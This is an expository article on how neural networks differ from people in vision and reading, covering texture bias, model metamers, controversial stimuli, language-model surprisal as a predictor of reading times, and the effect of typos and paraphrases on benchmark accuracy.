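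If the training images produce these differences, the differences may show only that networks and people have seen different things. The 2018 study tested how much the images matter by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. ResNet-50 trained on those pictures had a shape bias of 81%, up from 22%, with no change to its design. It was also more accurate under almost every kind of distortion except blur. On ordinary photographs, its top five guesses still included the right label 82.6% of the time.

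Less drastic changes to training also reduce texture bias. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that the way researchers crop, blur and recolour images during training affects texture bias much more than the network's design or training goal does. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes networks trained in a way that imitates how a child's sight develops, for instance by starting with blurred images. These networks had a higher shape bias than an adversarially trained network, whose shape bias was still well below the human range.

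A network's strong texture bias depends on the particular collection of photographs it was trained on, so the bias doesn't show that networks of this type can't recognise objects by shape. People's preference for shape may likewise depend on what they see as they grow up.

But training data can't fully explain how human-like a network is. Chang Ortega and colleagues trained 11 networks on the same images, and some were still more human-like than others. The amount of data alone doesn't explain CLIP's advantage either, since Noisy Student learned from nearly as many images and its mistakes were much less like people's. Changing the data can also improve one measure while barely changing another. Wolff and colleagues note that when earlier researchers trained networks on blurred images, error consistency with people rose slightly but stayed well below 0.2.

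## What networks treat as the same and people do not

An adversarial example changes a network's answer without changing the content of the picture. Excess invariance is the opposite fault, in which the content changes but the network's response doesn't. Some invariance is necessary, because a network that recognises dogs has to treat a dog facing left the same as one facing right. Invariance is excessive when the network ignores a difference that changes what people see in the picture.

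In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues argued that ordinary networks are both too sensitive to changes that are irrelevant to an image's class and too insensitive to changes that are relevant. They could change the class-defining content of almost any handwritten digit or ImageNet photograph without changing the network's hidden activations. They attributed this partly to the standard training loss, which does not encourage a network to use more evidence than it needs to pick the right label.

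Adversarial training could make this fault worse, because it rewards a network for not responding to changes. Suppose a designer guarantees that a digit classifier will keep its answer under any change with an L2 norm of up to 5. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, turning 20 black pixels white is a change of √20 ≈ 4.5. That is enough to draw a bar that turns a 1 into a 7, and a network that meets the guarantee would still call the 7 a 1.

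*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) reports small perturbations that changed the class human labellers chose, while the answers of leading robust networks, including some with mathematical guarantees, provably stayed the same. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that robust classifiers were more vulnerable to such changes than undefended ones. This problem arises when the perturbation limit is large enough to allow real changes of content. The usual limit for photographs, 4 steps out of 255, is too small to allow a change of content that a person would notice.

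### Making a model metamer

In colour vision, metamers are lights with different mixtures of wavelengths that look identical because they have the same effect on the eye's three kinds of colour receptor. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is a synthetic image that produces nearly the same activations in one layer of a network as a natural image does.

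To make one, they ran a photograph through a network and saved the activations $A$ of the chosen layer. They then started from random noise and, keeping the weights fixed, adjusted the pixels by gradient descent over 24,000 steps to bring the noise's own activations $A'$ as close as possible to $A$:

$$\text{minimise } \frac{\|A-A'\|}{\|A\|}$$

Two images are metamers for a network layer if they produce the same activations in it. Later layers receive only what that layer passes on, so their activations match too, and the network gives both images the same label. Activations in earlier layers can differ, and the two images may look nothing alike. If a layer recorded only average brightness, for instance, any two images with the same average brightness would be metamers for it.

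Feather and colleagues asked whether people would still put a metamer in the right category. Asking whether people could tell it from the original would be too strict a test for a network trained only to name objects, because people notice many differences that are irrelevant to that task. In each experiment, about 20 people saw images for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise, and picked one of 16 categories such as bear, chair or truck. With ordinary photographs, they were right about 89% of the time or more, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

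People recognised metamers of early layers, which looked much like the original photographs. They recognised fewer metamers of later layers, and were close to guessing on those of the last layers of all ten standard networks. Many of these late-layer metamers looked like static, yet the networks recognised them as easily as the photographs. At the time, three of the ten networks ranked first, second and fourth at predicting brain recordings. Across 26 networks, how well a network predicted recordings did not correlate significantly with how recognisable its metamers were to people.

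Neither training with labels nor texture bias was the cause. People also had trouble recognising metamers from networks that had learned without labels and from networks trained on repainted photographs to reduce their texture bias. Networks that did better on sketches and distorted pictures did not have more recognisable metamers. Two speech-recognition networks gave similar results when people had to pick the word they heard from 793 options.

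Starting the search from noise affects what the metamers look like. *Foveated metamers of the early visual system* warns that any experiment uses only a small subset of a model's metamers, and that the method of producing them can strongly affect the outcome. A search that starts from static tends to end at an image with as much static as possible while still matching the original at that layer. The metamers from late layers therefore show that some matches are unrecognisable, which is enough to show that those layers have lost information people use, but they don't show that most matches are unrecognisable. When Feather and colleagues made the search favour smooth images, people recognised more of the metamers, though still far fewer than natural images.

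Passing the test proves little, however. A "network" that simply copied its input would pass perfectly, because its only metamers would be the originals.

### What adversarial training changes

Every adversarially trained vision network that Feather and colleagues tested had metamers that were easier for people to recognise than its standard counterpart's. Training with random perturbations of the same size didn't have this effect. But people still recognised the adversarially trained networks' late-layer metamers less often than natural images, even though they had only 16 options to choose from, which lets people guess well from a badly distorted picture.

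More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across the 26 vision networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, but this mostly reflected the difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. One version of AlexNet smoothed its internal maps before shrinking them, and another began with filters modelled on V1. The two were equally robust, but people recognised the first version's metamers much more often.

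Robustness and recognisable metamers are separate requirements. A robust network gives the right label to every image that people can't tell from a given photograph. A network passes the metamer test if every image it treats as equivalent to that photograph is one that people would put in the same category. A network that labelled every image "dog" would never mislabel a dog, but it would fail the metamer test because it treats all images as equivalent.

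Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. Like people, the other networks generally failed to recognise the late-layer metamers of a standard ResNet50. Across 219 layers in various vision networks, people's recognition rates closely tracked the average rate of the other networks. Many of these invariances are therefore specific to one network, and adversarial training seems to work by removing some of them.

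Each network treats some inputs as the same when people and most other networks treat them as different, so the results don't divide networks as a group from people. People might also have invariances of their own. Feather and colleagues think it unlikely that every recognition system must have them, because changes in training and design reduced them in networks, but this doesn't show that people lack them.

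### Newer ways of finding invariances

A metamer search can change an image in any way that preserves the layer's response. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) tried to control the kind of change. They took an image that strongly activated one output of a ResNet50, such as "cup", and searched for images that differed from it as much as possible at an earlier stage while keeping that output high. Maximizing the difference in raw pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast. Maximizing it in a middle layer changed texture, and maximizing it in a late layer changed the object's pose.

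Twenty-five people then tried to recognise the images, choosing from 12 labels. With an adversarially trained ResNet50, the images became harder to recognise as the researchers targeted later stages. With the standard version they became easier, so the adversarially trained network's advantage shrank. Adversarial training limits the effect of small changes to pixels, and its benefit here was clearest for pixel changes. However, the outputs were only roughly constant. Changing the pixels as much as possible lowered the adversarially trained network's target output by about a third on average.

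Models fitted to brain recordings also differ in which images they treat as equivalent. Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, fitted 80 image classifiers from 15 design families to fMRI recordings from areas V1 and V4 in eight people. They then made 9,000 metamers, images altered with the aim of leaving the predicted brain response unchanged for every model in one family. On a scale where 0 meant identical predictions and 1 meant a difference as large as between two unrelated pictures, the remaining difference averaged 0.087 for models in that family and 0.413 for models in other families.

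If one model predicts that two pictures will produce the same brain response and another predicts clearly different responses, at least one model is wrong. Ono and colleagues didn't show anyone these pictures, called metamers, so they don't know which model is wrong. Most of the variation between pairs of model families came from how well each family's metamers worked in general and how tolerant each family was of others' metamers, rather than from anything specific to the pair.

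Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, started from people instead. They altered a photograph step by step, using an adversarially trained ResNet50 only to choose the directions of change. People saw the original and the altered version, then a third picture identical to one of them, and said which one it matched. Their answers determined the size of the next change, so the procedure converged on the point at which people began to see a difference.

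People were less sensitive to changes in features from an early layer than from a late one. Kamao and colleagues infer that the network's early processing matches people's less well than its late processing. This need not contradict the finding that late-layer metamers are the unrecognisable ones, because the experiments measured different things. Feather and colleagues looked for differences that a layer ignores but people need to recognise an object. Kamao and colleagues measured how far a layer's features can change before people notice. They also used texture-like statistics that leave out where things are in the picture, so their result provides little evidence about shape.

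Whether people judge two scenes to be the same also depends on where they have looked. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) describes scenes generated from the places a viewer had fixated on. The more closely such a scene matched the original in a network's features, the more often people judged the two to be the same. This pattern was less clear when the scenes were generated from randomly chosen places. A standard classifier has no fixations, since it processes the whole image at once.

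### Images that divide two networks

Metamers test one network at a time. To find out which of two networks is more like people, researchers need images on which the networks disagree, and ordinary photographs provide few. A good score on photographs can also mislead. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) gives the example of pets, which owners tend to photograph with phones, and wild animals, which professionals photograph with better cameras. A network could tell pets from wild animals by the traces the camera leaves in the picture, and would then agree with people without processing the animals as people do.

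Golan and colleagues therefore generated images to make two networks disagree. To make network $A$ see a 7 and network $B$ a 3, they started from noise and changed it to raise this score:

$$c = \min\{\,p_A(7),\; 1-p_A(3),\; p_B(3),\; 1-p_B(7)\,\}$$

If network $A$ gives the image a 95% probability of containing a 7 and 2% for a 3, while $B$ gives 90% for a 3 and 10% for a 7, the score is the smallest of 0.95, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.90, which is 0.90. The researchers used images that scored at least 0.75. A person can't agree with both networks about such an image, so any answer counts against at least one of them. The researchers also don't have to assume, as they would with adversarial examples, that an image's original label is still correct.

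Thirty people judged 720 of these images and 100 ordinary digits. They rated how likely each digit was to be present, so they could say that an image contained none. When both networks were ordinary classifiers, the image usually looked meaningless to people, so both networks were wrong. Even a network trained on extra pictures without digits found digits in such images. The model that best predicted people's ratings was generative, meaning it had learned what each digit looks like and chose the digit that best accounted for the picture.

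In a second experiment, 60 people judged small colour images made so that seven networks trained on CIFAR-10 would disagree about them. The network that best predicted people's answers had been trained both to label images and to model which images are likely. Two adversarially trained networks came next. On these controversial images alone, the first network did not differ significantly from the other two. On ordinary photographs, a conventional classifier did best. No network reached the noise ceiling in either experiment. Kriegeskorte said in a 2026 Zuckerman Institute interview, *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, that this is the usual outcome, but that some models are "clearly less wrong than others".

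When one of the two networks was adversarially trained and the other wasn't, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained one. This suggests only that such networks are more human-like than ordinary ones.

### Robust networks against each other

Reznik and colleagues compared four robust ImageNet networks (ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, Swin-L and ViT-B) using images made so that two networks would label them differently. In Golan and colleagues' experiments, such images were often unrecognisable, so Reznik and colleagues used an image generator trained on photographs. With eight labels, there are 56 ways to assign different labels to two networks. They made three images for each assignment and each of the six pairs of networks, or 1,008 in total. Ten of the 60 participants judged each image.

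On the images made to target it, each network matched people's answers about half the time, while the majority answer of the other viewers matched 85% to 87% of the time. The networks' average had to be 50%, because every answer agrees with one network of a pair and disagrees with the other. But one network could have scored above the others, and none did. Going by the simulations, a network that saw the images as people do would match about 87% of their answers. Each of the other three would then match only about 13% on the images that set it against that network, and would average about 38% overall if the three split the remaining images evenly.

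| Network | If ResNet-101 saw the images as people do | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 87% | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 38% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 38% | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 38% | 48.6% |

Both columns average 50%, but only the first contains a network that resembles people. The observed differences were not statistically significant, even within individual pairs, where people's answers favoured one network by at most 57.9% to 42.1%.

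When the comparison also accounted for how confident people and networks were, the two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, weakly resembled people, but the two transformers showed no significant resemblance.

Each of the four networks did better on images that targeted the other three, matching people on 64.6% to 72.0% of trials. The 17 robust networks that weren't used to make the images matched people on 67.3% of trials on average, a little over half the distance from the 50% expected by chance to the 81.3% agreement between two people. These 17 agreed with one another on only 67.2% of trials, no more than they agreed with people, so they don't seem to share a different way of sorting the images. The comparison may still favour people somewhat, because the researchers chose images that divide robust networks, not people.

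### How robust networks can be both like and unlike people

There is also good evidence that robust networks share some human sensitivities. Perturbations made with these networks change what people say they see, and similar perturbations control neurons in monkeys. Robust networks' metamers are also easier for people to recognise. Reznik and colleagues accept this evidence but argue that the similarity is partial.

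One reason is that adversarial training covers only images close to photographs. Changing every value in a photograph by 4 steps out of 255, the amount used in training these four networks, moves it an L2 distance of only about 6, whereas two typical photographs are about 130 apart. The training does not directly determine where the border between "lion" and "race car" lies in the space between them.

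The two kinds of experiment also require different changes to an image. To make one robust network classify a dog as a bird, a search can add a beak or feathers, which also affect people. But if the search is for an image that one network classifies as a lion and another as a race car, adding a clear mane won't work, because it would push both networks towards "lion". The search has to use features that the two networks weigh differently, so it finds what is peculiar to each network and misses much of what they share with each other and with people.

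Robust networks and people share some features, as successful attacks on people show, but controversial images reveal that they don't share all of them. Because these images are chosen to produce disagreement, they can't be used to estimate how often the differences matter on ordinary pictures.

Training networks to be more human-like may improve their robustness more than training them to be robust makes them human-like. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* cites work in which training networks to match recordings from monkey IT cortex made them more robust and brought their behaviour closer to people's. Another option is to train classifiers to model what whole images look like, so that they also learn about images far from the training photographs. The generative and hybrid models did best on digits and CIFAR-10, but Reznik and colleagues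 note that nobody has tested whether such classifiers place the borders between ImageNet categories where people do.

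## How language models and people read

Language models now predict the next word of a text better than people do, and this has made them a worse match for how people read. This is one of the best-measured differences between models and people in reading. With images, researchers mostly looked for cases where people succeed and networks fail.

### From the page to a prediction

People take in letters when they read and sounds when they listen, but a language model receives only tokens, so it has no direct access to the spelling of a common word. English tokens nearly always fit inside words, but Chinese has no spaces between words, and its token boundaries often don't match its word boundaries. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, compared a model's tokens with the word boundaries in three collections of Chinese eye-tracking data.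 In the largest, which used a detective novel, only about half of the text segments matched without merging. In a news report, the four characters for "these talents" form two words, "these" and "talents". The model's tokens split them after the third character, which gives "these people" and one leftover character.

Models also learn from far more text than people do. Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion words, while a child of 12 has encountered at most 100 million. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, point out that the models' training text includes much factual material, such as Wikipedia articles. Models also forget less of it, and can sometimes memorise a passage after only a handful of exposures.

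A reader soon forgets the exact wording of a passage and keeps only the gist, but a transformer can hold the exact wording of tens of thousands or even millions of words. Readers also slow down at hard words or go back to earlier ones, while a standard transformer puts every token through the same number of layers. It therefore has no reading time to compare with a person's, so researchers have to derive one from its predictions.

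### Surprisal

They do this with surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is in its context:

$$s(w_t) = -\log_2 p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gave to the word $w_t$, given the words before it. The result is in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one. The table shows this calculation for a short sentence, using invented probabilities.

| Word | Probability in context | Surprisal |
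|---|---|---|
| I | 1 in 32 | 5 bits |
| purchased | 1 in 2,048 | 11 bits |
| a | 1 in 4 | 2 bits |
| banana | 1 in 1,024 | 10 bits |

Multiplying probabilities means adding surprisals, so the whole sentence has a surprisal of 28 bits, or a probability of about 1 in 268 million. When a model splits a word into several tokens, researchers add the tokens' surprisals to get the word's surprisal.

According to surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, a word's difficulty rises in proportion to its surprisal. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) cites an estimate of roughly two extra milliseconds of reading time per bit of surprisal from GPT-2. If the sentence had ended in "cassowary", with a probability of about 1 in a million, the last word would have had 20 bits of surprisal instead of 10. On that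 estimate, a reader would take about 20 milliseconds longer to read "cassowary" than "banana".

The logarithm makes differences between unlikely words matter. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, point out that a rise in probability from 0.01% to 0.99% should help a reader exactly as much as a rise from 1% to 99%. Psychologists traditionally measured predictability by asking people to complete a sentence and counting the answers. That works for likely words, but Oh and Linzen estimate that measuring the difference between two unlikely words would take many millions of participants. So researchers use a language model's predictions in place of people's.

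Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, tested how well three small language models stand in for people by comparing the models' predictions with people's completions of 3,085 sentences. After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", for example, people most often wrote "hive", "swarm", "bee" or "nest". The best model's probabilities had a correlation of 0.425 with the human ones, while two of the models, Pythia and GPT-2, had a correlation of 0.92 with each other. Part of that gap is noise, since a word that only one or two people wrote has a poorly measured probability. Pythia and GPT-2 also reached their similar predictions differently, as the probability of the words people chose rose gradually through Pythia's layers but changed abruptly at the end of GPT-2.

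### Fitting surprisal to reading times

Researchers measure reading times in two ways. In self-paced reading, people press a key to reveal each word, and the time between presses counts as the reading time. In eye tracking, a camera records how long their eyes rest on each word.

Long words and rare words take longer in any context, so a raw correlation with surprisal would mean little. Researchers therefore fit a regression of this general form:

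$$\text{time}_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s_t + \beta_2 s_{t-1} + \beta_3\,\text{length}_t + \beta_4\,\text{frequency}_t + \dots$$

The previous word's surprisal is there because the difficulty of a word often shows up one word late. They then fit a baseline without the two surprisal terms, as *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026) describes, and compare how probable each version makes the observed reading times:

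$$\Delta LL = LL_{\text{with surprisal}} - LL_{\text{baseline}}$$

$LL$ is the logarithm of that probability. The larger the difference, the more the model's surprisal adds to what length and frequency already explain.

Surprisal usually improves predictions of reading time. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) cites evidence from eleven languages, and from more than 2.2 million English data points in which reading time rose linearly with surprisal. Two earlier studies of Chinese had found no reliable effect, but Zhu and colleagues found one in all three of their datasets.

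### Better predictors, worse fit

For years, language models that predicted text better also predicted people's reading times better. This suggested that engineers would improve models of human reading as a by-product of building better language models.

Oh and Schuler (2022) then found the opposite trend in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*. They tested 17 models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters, against self-paced reading times from 181 people who read ten stories and eye movements from ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials. In every family, the smallest model fitted these data best, and the fit worsened with each increase in model size.

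Larger models can also absorb more from their training text, so the cause might be size or data. In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023), the same two researchers separated the two effects using the Pythia models, eight networks of different sizes trained on the same text in the same order, with copies saved throughout training. Most of the models fitted reading times best after about two billion tokens, when size made no systematic difference. By the end of training, at about 300 billion tokens, every increase in size made the fit worse. The extra text seems to be the main cause of the worse fit, and larger models can make more use of it.

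Two billion tokens is still about 20 times what a child has encountered by the age of 12. If the match depended only on training a model on as much language as a person encounters, it should have peaked much earlier. These models presumably need more text than people do to learn the same ordinary predictions, and only later learn to make predictions that people don't.

The mismatch is concentrated in names, other nouns and adjectives. On the worst-fitting groups of these words, the average surprisal of the largest and smallest models typically differed by more than 2 bits. A large model gives "Presley" a high probability after "Elvis", but Oh and Schuler cite experiments in which people took longer over a name like this than over a common noun such as "singer", perhaps because the name brings so much else to mind.

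### Memory beyond the human

Oh and Linzen attribute the reversal to two kinds of memory in which models exceed people. One is long-term memory for training text. A model that has stored the fact will assign a high probability to "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", while many readers never knew it or have forgotten, and expect only some city or other. The pattern with names fits this account, and so does a study of specialist readers that Oh and Linzen cite. In that study, training models on some biology and physics text improved their match with readers who knew those subjects, but training on too much made the match worse.

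Language models and people also differ in short-term memory for the text at hand. When a passage repeats, a model can give each repeated word a probability close to 100%. In experiments, people predicted the repeated words less accurately, and their reading sped up less than it would have if they remembered the passage word for word. Nested clauses also strain human memory. In "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", the dog chased the cat, the cat loved the rat, and the rat ate the malt. Readers often lose track of who ate the malt, and they slow down at the main verb of such sentences more than models' word probabilities predict.

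If memory is the cause, restricting a model's memory should make its surprisal fit reading times better. Some studies have found that it does, either by giving the model only the last few words or by making it attend more to recent ones. Oh and Linzen still call the evidence preliminary. Most of it comes from newspaper articles and stories, which weren't written to vary the two kinds of memory separately.

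On this account, the models differ from people because they are better at predicting the next word. Knowing where Elvis Presley was born and remembering a passage exactly both help with this, and a model that lost these abilities would become more human-like but less accurate. A poor fit to reading times therefore does not show by itself whether the model's predictions are worse or better than people's.

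### Garden-path sentences

"The old man the boat" is a grammatical sentence meaning that old people crew the boat. Most readers take "the old man" as a unit and get stuck at the second "the", because "man" is actually the verb. Psychologists call this a garden-path sentence, since its opening leads readers towards the wrong structure.

Language models predict far too little difficulty in sentences like "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef", which Timkey and colleagues discuss. It means that someone fed lamb to the girl, who was upset. People take more than 300 milliseconds longer to read "was" and the next two words than when the sentence begins "The girl who was fed the lamb". GPT-2's surprisal over such stretches rises by only about 4 bits, which predicts a delay of about 8 milliseconds at two milliseconds per bit.

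Oh and Linzen suggested that models might avoid the trap by tracking several possible structures at once, which would be another case of superior short-term memory. Timkey and colleagues tested this with networks that predict a sentence's structure along with its words, which let them limit how many structures a network kept. They tried limits from 1,000 down to one and compared the results with the reading times of 2,000 people. Tighter limits generally raised the predicted delay, but it stayed far below the human delay, even when the researchers removed every structure that fitted the correct reading.

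So the networks gave "was" too high a probability even on a reading that makes it ungrammatical. Too much training text can't be the reason, because the main set of networks was trained on only 100 million words. Timkey and colleagues think that when a sentence breaks down, people also go back and work out its structure again. In an earlier eye-tracking study by Timkey and others, surprisal could account for the delay when readers did not look back, but it badly underpredicted how often they looked back.

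It is less clear that the models do better than people here. Low surprisal at "was" shows that the model gave the word a fairly high probability, but not that it identified who ate the lamb.

Yoshida and colleagues defend surprisal theory by arguing that its mismatch with human reading times comes from the models' probabilities. They trained GPT-2 further on garden-path sentences to make its surprisal match people's reading times, then tested it on sentences with different verbs. The table gives the share of the human delay that the smallest GPT-2 predicted at the word after the one that reveals the structure.

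| Sentence | What would remove the ambiguity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm | "who was" before "fed" | 7% | 73% |
| The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm | "that" after "found" | 19% | 83% |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm | a comma after "attacked" | 15% | 73% |

The adjusted model also fitted reading times on ordinary text better, although it had become worse at predicting that text. The method could not reproduce every reading difficulty. People read "attacked" more slowly in "The reporter that the senator attacked" than in "The reporter that attacked the senator", and most researchers attribute this to the effort of recalling "the reporter". Further training on such pairs captured at most 22% of the slowdown.

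If Yoshida and colleagues are right, people may have no separate repair step that shows up in reading times, and may instead have stronger expectations about sentence structure than models do. But adjusting a model to reproduce reading times shows only that suitable probabilities exist, not that people use them. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, which is that it is hard to see what evidence could refute the theory if researchers may adjust a model until it fits.

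### Fading memory and shallow expectations

The memory account suggests a remedy in building a model that forgets. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, trained small transformers on 10 million or 100 million words. Some had ordinary memory, while in the others the last three to seven words stayed fully available and earlier ones gradually faded. The researchers paired each model that forgot with an ordinary one that had the same starting weights and saw the same text in the same order.

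The forgetful models learned slightly better, scoring 1 percentage point higher on a grammar test with the smaller training set and 2.3 points higher with the larger one, presumably because most grammatical links are between nearby words. But they fitted people's reading times worse, in both self-paced reading and eye tracking. At this scale, too much training text can't be the reason. Memorising rare words doesn't explain it either, since the forgetful models did not underestimate how long people spend on those words.

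This result counts against the simple idea that human-like memory produces human-like predictions. It conflicts with the studies in which a preference for recent words improved the fit, but the methods differ. One of those studies tuned the preference to the reading times themselves, and another made memory fade over much longer stretches of text. Human forgetting is also selective, so a memory that fades only with distance imitates it crudely.

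In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) use the timing of eye movements to propose that reading speed mostly reflects simple statistics, such as how often one word follows another. Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and the brain needs at least 110 milliseconds of that time to prepare the next eye movement. It therefore has to commit to leaving a word within about 450 milliseconds of the eyes landing on the previous word. The brain response associated with retrieving a word's meaning occurs 300 to 500 milliseconds after the word appears, so the eyes often have to move on before the reader has fully worked the previous word into the sentence.

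They tested this by counting word sequences in text collections of up to trillions of tokens. Surprisal based on single words or pairs tracked reading times better than surprisal based on sequences of three to five words, and counting from more text did not worsen the fit for pairs. They then examined copies of language models saved during training. Across three families of models and two sets of eye-tracking data, the closer a model's surprisal was to that of word pairs, the better it tracked the time readers first spent on a word, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. Pythia's predictions come closest to the statistics of word pairs and triples after about two billion tokens of training, which is also when they best fit reading times.

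Many things change in a network during training, so these correlations don't prove the cause. If the account is right, the reversal is only weak evidence about understanding. Reading times would mostly reflect a quick first guess, and a powerful model would fit them badly because it predicts from much more of the context. Michaelov and Levy don't claim that people use only word pairs, and they cite evidence that stronger models are better at predicting some slower brain responses.

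Kuribayashi and colleagues passed the activations of each layer in 21 models to the model's output step and calculated next-word probabilities as if the network had stopped there. The final layer was rarely the best match for reading times. When the researchers compared each model's best layer instead, larger models generally did as well as smaller ones or better. Early layers fitted eye movements and self-paced reading, while later layers fitted slower measures, such as the time people take to choose which of two words continues a sentence.

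About 80% of the layers in the billion-parameter models typically beat the best score that any final layer in the family had achieved, so the fact that large models have more layers, and therefore more chances to contain a good one, can't explain much of the result. This suggests that a large model contains expectations much like a reader's first ones, and that the later layers refine them beyond what people manage. The early layers' surprisal was also the closest to surprisal calculated from word pairs, as Michaelov and Levy's account would predict. In a further test on 13 languages, however, larger models still fitted worse in several.

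The reversal may depend on what people read. Zhu and colleagues trained five Chinese models of different sizes on the same 30 billion tokens. Larger models fitted better on every measure for the detective novel, but the largest models fitted worse than smaller ones for news reports and encyclopedia-style passages. Resemblance to simple word statistics went with a better fit only for the news reports and encyclopedia-style passages.

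Oh and Linzen propose experiments that would test the memory account more directly. People would read factual sentences, such as the one about Elvis Presley's birthplace, and then report whether they had known each fact. If missing knowledge explains the poor fit, "Tupelo" should slow down mainly the readers who did not know the fact, and a large model should match the other readers fairly well. If eye movements depend on the last word or two, both groups should at first spend about as long on "Tupelo", and knowing the fact should affect only slower measures.

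## How small changes to a text affect models and people

Reading-time studies mostly use ordinary text, but other researchers alter a text and check whether a model's answer changes when it shouldn't, as they do with photographs. The definition of an adversarial example for images doesn't carry over directly to text. It limits a change to a size ε that people are unlikely to notice, but readers can see any changed word or character, as Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*. The size of a change is also a poor guide to its effect on meaning, since adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning and rewriting every word may preserve it.

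The Cyrillic "а" looks the same as the Latin "a", but computers store them as different characters, so a model receives different tokens. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) describes replacing characters such as "7" in exam questions with similar symbols. Popular chatbots recognised many of the substitutes, so the method uses only those that people read easily but the chatbots fail to identify when asked. GPT-3 was much worse with altered characters in general. *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (2023) reports that it often failed to recover words that people had marked as legible.

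For most changes to a text, researchers use "doesn't change the meaning" as the standard instead of "too small to see", and ultimately only people can judge whether a change meets it. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower test, in which a change must leave the correct answer the same and keep the information needed to find it. A language model checked 100 examples of each kind of change in each set of questions. Three experts also checked 35 examples of each of the kinds most likely to lose information, such as typos and deleted words. The changes kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of the cases judged.

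### Typos, stray characters and paraphrases

Romanou and colleagues altered the questions in several standard tests for language models. The table covers six multiple-choice tests of knowledge, mathematics and logic. For each type of change, it shows the percentage-point drop in accuracy from the most damaging version, averaged over the tests.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other changes to words | Stray characters around the question | Added context | Paraphrase |
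|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These are worst cases, so a typical change lowers scores by less. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, by about 2 points. The small losses from paraphrasing may understate its effect, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues suggest that it may have standardised the wording and made the questions easier. GPT-5 might have done better with more time to reason, but reasoning step by step before answering reduced Claude's average loss from three kinds of change to words only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

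A single change to the text altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. This is a problem for anyone choosing a model by its rank, though models with similar scores can swap places even if their scores drop only slightly.

To separate hard questions from fragile ones, the researchers split the variance in a model's results into two parts. Write $Y$ for whether an answer is right (1) or wrong (0), $D$ for the question and $P$ for the version of its wording:

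$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\text{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]$$

The first part is large if a model consistently gets some questions right and others wrong. The second is large if rewording a question changes whether the model gets it right. The second part made up roughly half the total for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

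These shares can be large even when rewording affects few questions. Suppose a model always gets 99 of 100 questions right, and gets the last one right in half of its versions. Rewording then accounts for about 0.0025 of a total variance of 0.0050, or half, although it affects only one question in 100. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so some of the variation may come from randomness in how models choose their words.

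Both commercial models date from 2025 and newer ones have since replaced them, so the strongest models of late 2026 may lose less.

### What similar changes do to people

The experts who checked the altered questions did not have to answer them, so we can't compare the models' loss with a human one. But typos do slow people down. Keith Rayner and colleagues found in 2006 that swapping letters inside words slowed reading by about 11%, contrary to a popular internet text that claims people read jumbled words perfectly well if the first and last letters stay in place. Swaps at the ends of words slowed reading by about 26%, and swaps at the beginnings by about 36%.

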